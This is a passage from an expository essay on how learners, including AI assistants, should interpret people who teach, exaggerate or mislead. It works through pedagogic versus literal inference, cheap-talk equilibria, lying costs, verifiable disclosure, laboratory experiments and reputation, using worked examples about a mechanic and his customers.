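Benavoli and colleagues also describe an exception. Suppose inspection is better by the employee's own values, but she knows that if the assistant asks her, she will misjudge the case and choose the refund. They argue that her best message is then one that makes the assistant rate the refund higher too. This seems right only if the payoff counts what she will want at the moment of choosing. If it counts what is better by her values, she instead has a reason to exaggerate her preference for inspection, so that the assistant is sure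 enough to go ahead without asking. Either way, she has a reason to misreport even though she and the assistant want the same thing. The researchers expect such lies not to benefit her when the two deal with each other repeatedly, because each lie depends on foreseeing one particular misjudgement, but they leave the proof to future work.

The result also applies only when the assistant serves one person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people with different goals may again have reasons to mislead an assistant that serves them all.

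### Helpful untruths

The proof assumes that an honest message would leave the assistant with the right ranking. This assumption may fail if the person has only a few things she can say or do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

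If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. Suppose the robot assumes that she makes what she likes best. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If it sees one of each, it concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. She does better overall by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

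Now suppose she speaks instead, and can say only that she prefers staples, prefers paperclips or likes them equally. Her best choice is to say she likes them equally. This is a lie, because she knows it is untrue, but the robot serves her better if it believes her. People do something similar in ordinary conversation. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) cites studies in which people tried to help by rounding numbers, telling white lies out of politeness and endorsing statements that were false but useful.

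Cooperative speakers also act strategically, without saying anything false. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. The efficient route went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A route chosen to teach visited the other valuable area too. Across 500 randomly drawn goals, robots that learned from the teaching routes served the person better than robots that learned from the efficient ones. The researchers concluded that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate this way, even if the robot's software assumes they are just doing the task.

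### Reading an action as a lesson

If people teach, it seems a learner should interpret what they do as teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the learner is wrong about whether a person is teaching. They call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal, and a learner literal if it assumes that she does. A *pedagogic* person chooses what will best teach a literal learner, and a pedagogic learner assumes that the person is pedagogic.

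In their example, a robot watches someone walk across a park to learn whether people may walk on the grass. It knows the pavement is always allowed and starts with a 50% chance that the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

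The robot sees someone on the pavement. A literal learner reasons that this would happen half the time if the grass were allowed and every time if it were forbidden, so the probability that it is allowed is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

When a teacher stays off the grass, a pedagogic learner reasons that she would have used it if she could, so the learner assigns zero probability to the grass being allowed. Either learner is certain that the grass is allowed after seeing someone on it.

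One way to compare the four possible pairings is to square the difference between the learner's probability that the grass is allowed and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if not), then average the result over all the cases.

| Person | Learner | Average squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

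A literal learner watching a pedagogic person draws a conclusion that is too weak but in the right direction. A pedagogic learner watching a literal person over-interprets her and is sometimes certain of something false. Its error is 0.25, the same as if it had ignored her and kept its probability at one half.

Milli and Dragan proved that the pairings come in this order in every common-payoff game. Write U(H, R) for the payoff when the person follows strategy H and the learner follows strategy R, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

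U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has one line for each inequality:

- The pedagogic learner's strategy is a best response to the pedagogic person, so no other learner does better with her.
- The pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal learner as the literal person does, which is what makes her pedagogic.
- The literal learner's strategy is a best response to the literal person.

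Only the second line depends on how people behave, and the condition is mild. People do not have to teach well, as long as trying to teach does not leave a literal learner worse off than if they had not tried. If their attempts confuse the learner, the chain no longer holds.

The theorem shows which mistake is worse, but a designer also needs to know how often each would happen. In the grass example, the pedagogic learner has the lower average error if more than 60% of people teach. A learner given the proportion of people who teach can do better than either. If half of all people teach, it should give the grass a probability of 0.2 after seeing someone on the pavement.

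### A test with people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Each participant moved across a grid towards a goal worth ten points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty per step, which made eight possible sets of rules. A learner watched the route and had to work out which set applied.

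One group of participants earned money only for their own points. The researchers told the other group that someone else would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also be paid for that person's points. People in the second group tended to visit several safe colours, and some walked in loops over safe tiles.

As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic learner watching people who were not teaching did significantly worse than a literal learner watching people who were teaching. When people were trying to teach, the pedagogic learner still did no better than the literal one, even though its assumption seemed to be true. It did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that assuming teaching does harm when people teach.

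The pedagogic learner did outperform the literal learner when Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly. The problem was therefore that real teachers did not behave like the model, even though its settings had best matched human demonstrations in earlier work. Some participants may hardly have been teaching. The literal model fitted 89.7% of the first group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the second group. When 70% of simulated people taught and the rest did not, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed.

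This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic learner would still have been ahead. The participants must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers could not identify. Milli and Dragan see this as the better argument for literal learners, since a designer can't correct for departures nobody has identified.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the learner a more accurate model of people may not solve this problem. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted the participants' moves far better than either pure model, but the learner that used it was no better at inferring the rules.

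They explain how this can happen with a small example. People have one of two goals, A or B, and do one of three things. Only people with goal A do the first, only people with goal B do the third, and both sometimes do the second. The data contain nine observations:

| Goal | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models make the same predictions about people with goal A. For people with goal B, the first model gives the second action a probability of 1/3 and the third 2/3, and the second model reverses these numbers. The first model predicts behavior better, making the observed actions four times as probable. But the learner only needs a model to interpret the second action, because the other actions reveal the goal. If the learner assumes that the two goals are equally common, it will conclude from the first model that someone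 who does the second action is equally likely to have either goal. With the second model, it will give goal B a probability of 2/3, which is the actual share of people doing the second action who have that goal. The joint probability that the learner assigns to all nine people's true goals is 0.125 with the first model and 0.148 with the second.

The example depends on a second mistake in the learner, which assumes that the goals are equally common when B is twice as common as A. The first model matches people's behaviour exactly and does worse only because of this mistake. With the right prior, it would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. An accurate model can therefore lead to worse inferences when something else in the learner is wrong, and real learners usually have several things wrong at once.

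Later work has been more encouraging about improving models. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred goal. To get this result, they had to change the simulated person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the learner happened to see. They then proved a limit on the damage for better-behaved cases:

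expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model.

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's behaviour differs from what the learner expects. The limit holds if, roughly speaking, making an outcome more valuable never brings a person back to an option she had already turned away from. The constant *c* measures how strongly this condition holds.

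Hong and colleagues also had ten people steer a simulated lunar lander. The pilots misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that took them for experts could easily misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pilots, then moved the learner's model in steps from expert flying towards the imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the better the learner inferred the location of the landing pad. This suggests that Milli and Dragan's example is not typical, but does not contradict it, because lowering the limit on the error does not guarantee that every improvement to the model reduces the error itself.

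The kind of mistake a learner expects also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a learner assumed that people were roughly rational when they were biased, for example by being short-sighted. This assumption harmed the learner's inferences much more than the biases themselves did.

### When assuming teaching helps

In a later experiment with words, the learner that considered the speaker's purpose did better. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues had 99 people act as guides for mushroom-picking tourists. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see and up to three that the guide could not. The guide could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that spotted mushrooms are worth one point. Guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible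 patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit other patches too.

The researchers fed all 2,772 statements to several simulated listeners and measured how well each then chose in unseen patches.

| Listener | Average reward in unseen patches |
|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes that every guide has the same number of patches in mind (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Knows how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 |
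| Infers from each statement how far ahead the guide was thinking | 0.94 |

Even the listeners that made a fixed assumption about the guides beat the literal one, partly because this literal listener was weaker than Milli and Dragan's. It followed an instruction when it could and otherwise chose at random, so being told to take the spotted red mushroom didn't help it choose in patches without one. Milli and Dragan's literal learner infers goals from actions, so its nearest counterpart here is the listener that assumes guides are thinking only about the visible patch. That listener did worse than the one that worked out how far ahead each guide was thinking.

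The guides were also more truthful than the theory predicted. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's reward should sometimes say that spotted mushrooms are worth two points when they are worth one, because the larger number makes the tourist more likely to choose them. The guides regularly chose the true statement even when the false one would have helped more. A listener that expected helpful exaggeration and discounted the numbers would have misread the guides. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a learner could draw stronger conclusions by accounting for this preference for truth.

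A learner that assumes it is being taught also does well when the teacher is a program designed to teach. In a simulated task with coloured balls, *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) found that a pedagogic teacher and a learner that expected one reached perfect accuracy twice as fast as a literal teacher and learner. The pedagogic pair, in which the learner's assumption is true by design, is the combination that Milli and Dragan rank first.

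In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic learner for a different reason: it gives people more control. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left. The person places one, then the robot places the other. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

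If she wants the first shape, she puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would have done the same half the time. If it gave the first shape probability *b* before her move, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b), by the same arithmetic as in the park. When *b* is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. She can't get the shape she wants then, because putting her own block on top would also have made it impossible.

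A pedagogic robot takes a block at the side to mean that a person wants the first shape and a block on top to mean that they want the second, so the person can get either shape whatever the robot initially believed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal equilibrium. In reply to Milli and Dragan, they argue that a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do even if its model of them is inaccurate.

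The pedagogic robot can also respond to signals that nobody meant to send. Suppose 20% of people want the first shape. The literal robot always builds the second, so it fails those 20%. If nobody is teaching, the pedagogic robot fails 40%, because half of the people who want the second shape start at the side and the robot takes this as a request for the first. It fails fewer people than the literal robot only if more than half of people are teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method in simulation, without human participants, so they do not know how many people would teach.

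People who use the same robot every day can learn how it will interpret a block placed at the side, and for them the extra control is probably worthwhile. A newcomer may have put the block there for no particular reason. A learner that can't tell which kind of person it is dealing with should allow for both, as the best listener in the mushroom experiment did. If it must choose one assumption for people who have never thought about how it will interpret them, taking them literally is usually safer, even though they share its goal.

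## When the speaker gains by misleading

While a mechanic who shares his customer's goal may exaggerate to help her, one who gains by misleading her exaggerates to help himself. If he also knows that she will allow for this, what he can convey depends on the equilibrium, in which his way of speaking and her way of listening are best responses to each other.

How a customer should interpret a seller's claims depends on what the seller gives up by making them. Economists call claims *cheap talk* if the seller gives up nothing by making them, they bind no one, and the customer can't check them.

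### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The mechanic hides a coin in one hand and bets the customer 10 that she can't guess which. "It's in my left," he says. If she believed statements like this, he would always name the empty hand, and if she always guessed the opposite, he would always tell the truth. The only stable outcome is one in which his words don't help her.

The same holds for any cheap talk between two players when one can gain only what the other loses. The argument has four premises:

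1. The mechanic can say any sentence, whatever the truth is, at no cost.
2. The customer can ignore him. In equilibrium she therefore does at least as well, on average, as she would have done without hearing anything.
3. He can say the same sentence every time. Whatever she does in reply, she does it without any information, so she can't do better than her best uninformed choice.
4. Her gain is his loss. In equilibrium he does at least as well as he would by repeating himself, so she does no better than she would have done without hearing anything.

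The second and fourth premises together imply that she does exactly as well as if he had kept quiet. His words might still be correlated with the truth, but they never give her a reason to choose differently. If even one of his sentences had made a different choice better for her, she would have done better overall than if he had kept quiet.

Game theorists call an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information a *babbling equilibrium*. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when both players want the same thing, because a speaker whose messages are ignored loses nothing by sending meaningless ones, and the listener loses nothing by ignoring them. The theory can therefore show that informative talk is possible, but not that it will occur.

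Even the first of these can be hard to establish. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has any equilibrium in which the receiver does better than under babbling. Unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, no method is fast for every such game once there are many states and actions. The paper also gives fast methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the receiver has only two actions, or when the number of states is small and fixed.

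### When interests partly overlap

Most mechanics want their customers' brakes to work, but would also like to sell a little more repair work than the brakes need. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies this mix of shared and conflicting interests.

Let *s* be the share of the braking system that needs replacing, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The mechanic knows *s*. The customer hears what he says and then decides what share, *a*, to replace. Her loss is (a − s)², so she wants to replace exactly what needs replacing. His loss is

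(a − s − b)²,

where *b* is his bias. If b = 0.1, he wants her to replace a tenth of the system more than she should, and he would be unhappy if she replaced much more than that.

He can't credibly tell her the exact share, because if she believed him, he would add 0.1 to it. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, and so on without end.

He may still be able to tell her credibly whether her brakes need a little work or a lot. Suppose he says "a little" when *s* is below some cut-off *c* and "a lot" when it is above. The customer then does best to replace the average share for the message she hears, which is c/2 after "a little" and (1 + c)/2 after "a lot".

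For the mechanic to keep to this rule, he must be indifferent between the two messages when *s* is exactly *c*. The share he would then like her to replace, c + b, has to lie halfway between her two responses:

c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 1/4 + c/2.

This gives

c = 1/2 − 2b.

The share he wants is closer to her response to "a little" when *s* is lower than *c*, and closer to her response to "a lot" when *s* is higher, so he has no reason to break the rule in either case.

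With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The customer replaces 0.15 of the system if the mechanic says "a little" and 0.65 if the mechanic says "a lot". If *s* is 0.3, the mechanic wants 0.4 of the system replaced, which is 0.25 away from both amounts.

Her expected loss is the average squared distance between her choice and *s*. For an interval of length *w* this is w²/12, and *s* falls in the interval with probability *w*, so her total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without any message she would replace half the system and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The biased mechanic's two vague phrases therefore reduce her expected loss by 63%.

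"A little" is the more precise message because its range is less than half as wide as the other's. The mechanic wants her to think the share is higher than it is, so she has more reason to believe him when he says it is low.

If the bias is smaller, he can draw finer distinctions. The same condition applies at every cut-off, so each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three intervals would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the whole range, so at most two fit.

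| Mechanic's bias | Most intervals he can distinguish | Shortest and longest interval | Customer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 and 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and only babbling is left. A mechanic with that bias who sees perfect brakes wants the customer to replace a quarter of them. She would replace none if he said "a little" and half if he said "a lot", so he is indifferent between the two even when he has the least reason to exaggerate. With any larger bias he would always say "a lot", and she would learn nothing from it. Talk can therefore convey nothing even between people whose interests still overlap a good deal.

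Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, speakers in a much wider class of games also divide the range into intervals and in effect report only which one contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

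The mechanic suffers from his bias too. His expected loss is always the customer's plus b², which comes to 0.041 in the two-message equilibrium. If he could commit to reporting *s* exactly, his loss would be 0.01. He would prefer to give up the ability to exaggerate, but promising to be accurate doesn't commit him, because a promise is also cheap talk.

A credulous customer can do better than a strategic one here. If she always replaces whatever share the mechanic names, and he knows this, he names *s* plus 0.1, or the whole system if that would be more than 1. Her expected loss is then about 0.009, less than a third of her loss in the two-message equilibrium. She has in effect let him decide, and since he no longer expects her to second-guess him, he has no reason to be vague. Such credulity beats every equilibrium in the model until the bias reaches about 0.33, after which she would do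 better to ignore him. A learner facing speakers with small, known biases may therefore lose more by second-guessing them than by taking them literally, provided the speakers know it will do so.

### Costly lies and credulous listeners

Lying often has drawbacks for the speaker. A mechanic may hate lying, or fear a fine if someone finds out. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009), these drawbacks grow as the speaker departs further from the truth. The usual result is inflated language, in which speakers almost always claim more than they would if the listener already knew the facts.

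A simple version adds a penalty for lying, k(m − s)², to the mechanic's loss, where *m* is the share he claims needs replacing and *k* measures how much he minds lying. If the scale is long and the true share is not near either end, his claim settles at about b/k above the truth. The customer knows this and subtracts it, so she replaces the right amount. Claiming more would move her a little closer to what he wants, but the added penalty would cancel the gain. If b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, he overstates by 0.2 and she subtracts 0.2.

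These lies fool nobody, and he is penalized for each one. But he can't simply stop, because if he told the truth, she would still subtract 0.2 and replace too little. An honest newcomer to a trade where everyone exaggerates has the same problem.

Inflation also makes the highest claims less informative. Kartik found that speakers with the highest values end up making the same highest claims, however much they mind lying, so the listener can't tell them apart. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) describes a real case. Analysts at the bank Merrill Lynch rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). During the technology bubble, their star analyst Henry Blodget never gave an internet stock a 4 or a 5, so an investor who knew his habits would have read a 3 as a warning. He kept a favourable rating on a marketing firm called LifeMinders while its price fell from $22.69 to between $3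 and $5, and told colleagues by email that he thought the stock was terrible. Regulators later banned him from the industry for life.

Many investors did not know this, and analysts' optimism deceives some of them, as Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) note. Their model in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* includes some credulous listeners, who believe whatever they hear. Their presence leads speakers to exaggerate, much as lying costs do. In the mechanic's case, if a fraction *q* of customers are credulous and the rest subtract the inflation, he overstates by about b/q on a long scale. With b = 0.1, he overstates by about 0.2 if half his customers are credulous and 0.4 if a quarter are.

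The rarer credulous customers are, the worse each of them does, because they replace *s* + b/q, which is more than even the mechanic wants. Strategic customers work out *s* exactly, but only because the credulous customers are there. The mechanic stops exaggerating when the credulous customers' overspending begins to bother him as much as he would gain from the strategic ones. If everyone were strategic and lying carried no penalty, nothing would limit his exaggeration, and he could convey no more than "a little" or "a lot".

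### When statements can be checked

A customer can sometimes ask for proof. Kartik traces the theory of this case to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who in 1981 each assumed that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it, which lets a listener treat silence as evidence.

Suppose the mechanic also sells used cars. Each car is worth between 1,000 and 10,000, in steps of 1,000, with each value equally likely. An inspector has given him a certificate for each car that proves its value, and he can show it or hide it. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth.

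If he never showed a certificate, buyers would pay the average, 5,500, so he would do better to show the certificate for every car worth 6,000 or more. Buyers would realize that the remaining cars were worth 3,000 on average, so he would start showing certificates for those worth 4,000 and 5,000. That would leave cars worth 1,000 to 3,000, with an average of 2,000, and he would show the certificate for those worth 3,000 too. After one more round, the only certificate he has any reason to hide is the one for a car worth 1,000, and buyers know it. Economists call this *unravelling*. Buyers learn what each car is worth, even though he would like every car to seem as good as possible.

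Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has a certificate. If half of all sellers never had their cars inspected, a seller who showed no certificate might not have one. Buyers would then pay about 4,640 for a car shown without a certificate, and sellers whose inspected cars were worth 4,000 or less would withhold their certificates. Unravelling also stops early if showing the certificate costs something, or if buyers, like the receivers in Farina and colleagues' urn experiment, infer too little from what they have not been shown.

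Being able to check a claim can therefore help a learner more than a good estimate of the speaker's motives. The car buyers need to know only that the seller wants a high price and has the certificate.

### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have tested cheap-talk theory directly, because an experimenter can set the conflict of interest and record what the sender knew. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at the University of California, Los Angeles play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. A computer picked a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who told the receiver which number it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, while senders earned most if the receiver's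 choice was higher than the secret number by a certain amount, called the bias, which both players knew. No two people played each other twice, so senders had no reputation to protect.

A correlation of 1 in the table means two numbers always rise and fall in step, and 0 means they have no such relationship. The theoretical figures come from the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Secret number and message (theory / people) | Message and action (theory / people) | Secret number and action (theory / people) |
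|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, people communicated less as the conflict grew. But except when the bias was smallest, senders revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more. This extra honesty and trust did not always help. With biases of 1.2 and 2, the receivers' choices matched the secret number less closely than in equilibrium (last column), perhaps because senders and receivers were using different codes. For example, a receiver would err by subtracting the bias from an honest message or by believing an exaggerated one.

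When the bias was 4, babbling was the only equilibrium and receivers should have chosen 5 every time. Senders claimed the number was 9 in 332 of 580 rounds. The number averaged 6.0 in those rounds, and receivers chose 6.6 on average. When senders claimed 5, the number averaged only 3.3, because many of them had seen a 1 and added their bias of 4. Receivers chose 4.3 on average after those claims. The few claims of 1 were mostly true.

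Receivers earned less because they trusted the senders. Cai and Wang calculated how much receivers would have earned by interpreting the senders' messages in different ways in a session of 31 rounds with a bias of 4.

| How the receiver listens | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| Believes every message | 58.2 |
| As the participants did | 65.7 |
| Ignores every message | 71.6 |
| Assumes that every sender adds the full bias | 71.9 |
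| Responds as well as possible to what senders really did | 76.6 |

The participants would have done better by ignoring the messages. Yet the messages did contain useful information, and a receiver who knew the senders' actual habits would have earned five points more than one who ignored every message.

Cai and Wang considered two explanations. The first, *level-k* reasoning, starts with senders who tell the truth and receivers who believe them. Senders at the next level exaggerate to exploit those receivers, receivers at that level discount the exaggeration, and so on. Of 32 participants, two were nearly always truthful as senders, eight mostly added the bias, fourteen reasoned further than that, and eight fitted no type. A truthful sender could expect 22.8 points per round, while one who responded as well as possible to the receivers could expect 50.3. The second explanation is that people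 understand what others are doing but make mistakes, and make mistakes that lose few points more often than ones that lose many. Both explanations fit the data fairly well. The types at the higher levels behave so similarly that Cai and Wang did not consider their classification conclusive.

They could rule out some simpler explanations. Receivers might have deferred to senders as experts, but the results hardly changed when the senders' own information was sometimes wrong. Inexperience does not seem to explain the results either, as people were no closer to equilibrium after 31 rounds than at the start.

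Wang and colleagues investigated the cause by tracking where senders looked on the screen and how wide their pupils opened. They used a similar game with secret numbers from 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. With the largest bias, the correlation between the secret number and the message was 0.34, although the two should have been unrelated in equilibrium. Senders spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number. A receiver doesn't know which number is true, so this suggests that senders had trouble seeing the game from the receiver's side. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies.

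Wider pupils could indicate guilt or effort. Guilt alone probably doesn't explain them, because the senders who looked more at the receivers' payoffs told bigger lies (0.88 steps from the truth on average, compared with 0.71). The evidence comes from only ten senders, but it fits the idea that working out a good lie is hard. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found more support for this idea in Taiwan. People there again revealed too much in the original game but came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three numbers.

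If lying takes effort, the effort may leave traces that a listener can use. When Wang and colleagues predicted the secret number from the message and the sender's gaze, they were wrong 29% of the time with a bias of 1 and 38% with a bias of 2, compared with 59% and 78% for the receivers. Senders did not know that anyone would use their gaze this way. If they had, they could have stared at the wrong row on purpose.

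How much people over-communicate varies by setting. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders with private motives competed to influence one receiver and exaggerated more as the game went on. Receivers can also be too skeptical. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites studies in which people discounted information too heavily.

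A learner that assumes fully rational speakers would have ignored every sender in Cai and Wang's game when the bias was 4. It would have avoided being misled and outscored the human receivers, but it would not have used the information that honest senders and clumsy liars revealed. Assuming that all senders exaggerate in the same simple way would have added almost nothing to its score. To earn the extra five points, it would have needed an estimate of how many senders were of each kind.

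Such an estimate can go out of date. Cai and Wang's best listener does well against those senders, who did not know that anyone would exploit their habits. If a learner deals with the same people often enough for them to notice how it reacts, they may exaggerate more, and equilibrium becomes a better guide to what they will say. The senders were also students playing with abstract numbers for modest sums, so the proportion of truthful speakers among mechanics, or people who label data for AI systems, has to be measured separately.

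### One sentence from three mechanics

Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that 90% of her braking system needs replacing. If he knows his job and wants exactly what she wants, she should replace 90% of it.

The second mechanic has a bias of 0.1, and he and his customers have settled into the equilibrium with two messages. His "ninety per cent" is one way of saying "a lot". It means more than 30% needs replacing, and she should replace 65%.

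The third gains whatever she loses, so she should replace half, as she would have without asking him. If she had him take the wheels off and show her the parts, his motives would no longer matter, and he would be as useful as the first.

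## Learning whom to believe over repeated encounters

A customer who doesn't know whether she can trust her mechanic can keep going back and check what he tells her. Over the years she finds that the bulb really had blown and the wiper blades really had split. This record should help her decide whether to believe his next claim, but he may know she is keeping it.

### Counting true statements

The simplest method is to count. Suppose she assumes that he tells the truth with some fixed probability, and at first treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If *t* of his first *n* statements were true, Bayes' rule gives the next one a probability of

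(t + 1)/(n + 2)

of being true. After 18 true statements out of 18, that is 19/20, or 95%.

Suppose all 18 concerned small repairs, and a lie about any of them would have earned him 10. On the nineteenth visit he falsely tells her that she needs a new gearbox, a job that would earn him 1,500. That is more than eight times the 180 he gave up to raise her trust in him to 95%.

Counting also leads her to forgive him too easily. If she discovers the lie, his record is still 18 out of 19, and her trust falls only to 0.90. If she pays for repairs whenever her trust is above 0.8, she will believe three more lies in a row.

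The formula fails because it assumes that he is as likely to lie about a gearbox as about a bulb. A mechanic who lies only when he can make more than 1,000 has the same perfect record on bulbs as an honest one. If she thought at first that the two kinds were equally common, she should still think so after 18 bulbs, or after 1,800. She can learn more from the record about his competence, because that doesn't depend on the fee, although a bulb is easier to diagnose than a gearbox.

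She could instead weight each true statement by what he gave up to make it. His 18 small truths would then count as only 0.12 of a statement when measured against a lie worth 1,500, and her trust would be 1.12/2.12, or 0.53. To reach 95%, he would have to pass up lies worth 27,000 in total, and nobody would give up that much to be believed about a single gearbox. A small lie should still count in full, because someone who lies for 10 will probably lie for 1,500. To use this method, she needs to know roughly what each lie would have earned him, and a mechanic who expects a bigger prize later could still profit by telling the truth until then.

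### Investing in trust and cashing it in

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Speakers become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when they gain by exploiting that reputation. As Morris (2001) notes in *Political Correctness*, in both Sobel's model and a later one by Bénabou and Laroque, an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

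This only works if the listener is unsure of the speaker's motives. A customer who knew that the mechanic gained whatever she lost would ignore him, however often he had been right. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, had studied the same issue in other games with a fixed number of rounds, where reputation can start to matter once players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

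A two-visit example shows the effect of the stakes. On each visit to a mechanic, one of two equally likely parts has failed, and the mechanic knows which. He names one, and the customer splits her repair budget between the two. Her loss is the stake times the square of the share she spends on the wrong part, so she does best to give the part he names a share equal to the probability that he is telling the truth. After each visit, she learns which part had failed. Half of all mechanics always tell the truth, and the other half gain whatever she loses.

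On the second visit a dishonest mechanic has no reputation left to protect, so he lies. On the first visit a lie pays immediately but gives him away, and she will ignore him next time. If dishonest mechanics always lied on the first visit, one true statement would convince her that he was honest, and it would be worth his while to make it. If they never lied on the first visit, a true statement would prove nothing, and he might as well lie. In equilibrium he does each some of the time, with probabilities that make the two equally profitable:

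S₁(2t − 1) = S₂(r² − 1/4).

S₁ and S₂ are the stakes on the first and second visits, *t* is the probability that the first statement is true, and *r* = 0.5/*t* is the probability that he is honest given that the first statement proved true. The left side is what he gains by lying now, and the right side is what he gains later by still being believed.

| Second stake compared with the first | Dishonest mechanics who tell the truth on the first visit | Chance that the first statement is true | Chance that he is honest after it proves true |
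|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 32% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 10 times as large | 75% | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 100 times as large | 96% | 0.98 | 0.51 |

When the second visit matters a hundred times as much as the first, the customer can safely act on what the mechanic says about the small repair, but his being right about it is almost no evidence of whether to believe him about the large one. His concern for his reputation still helps her, because without a second visit every dishonest mechanic would lie on the first, and his words would be worthless to her.

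### When honest advisers protect their reputations

In this example, the honest mechanic always tells the truth. Morris asked what happens if the honest mechanic also considers his reputation when deciding what to say. In Morris's model, a good adviser wants the same thing as the listener, while a bad one always pushes in the same direction, like a mechanic who recommends new brakes to everybody. The adviser's information is sometimes wrong, and the listener learns the truth afterwards.

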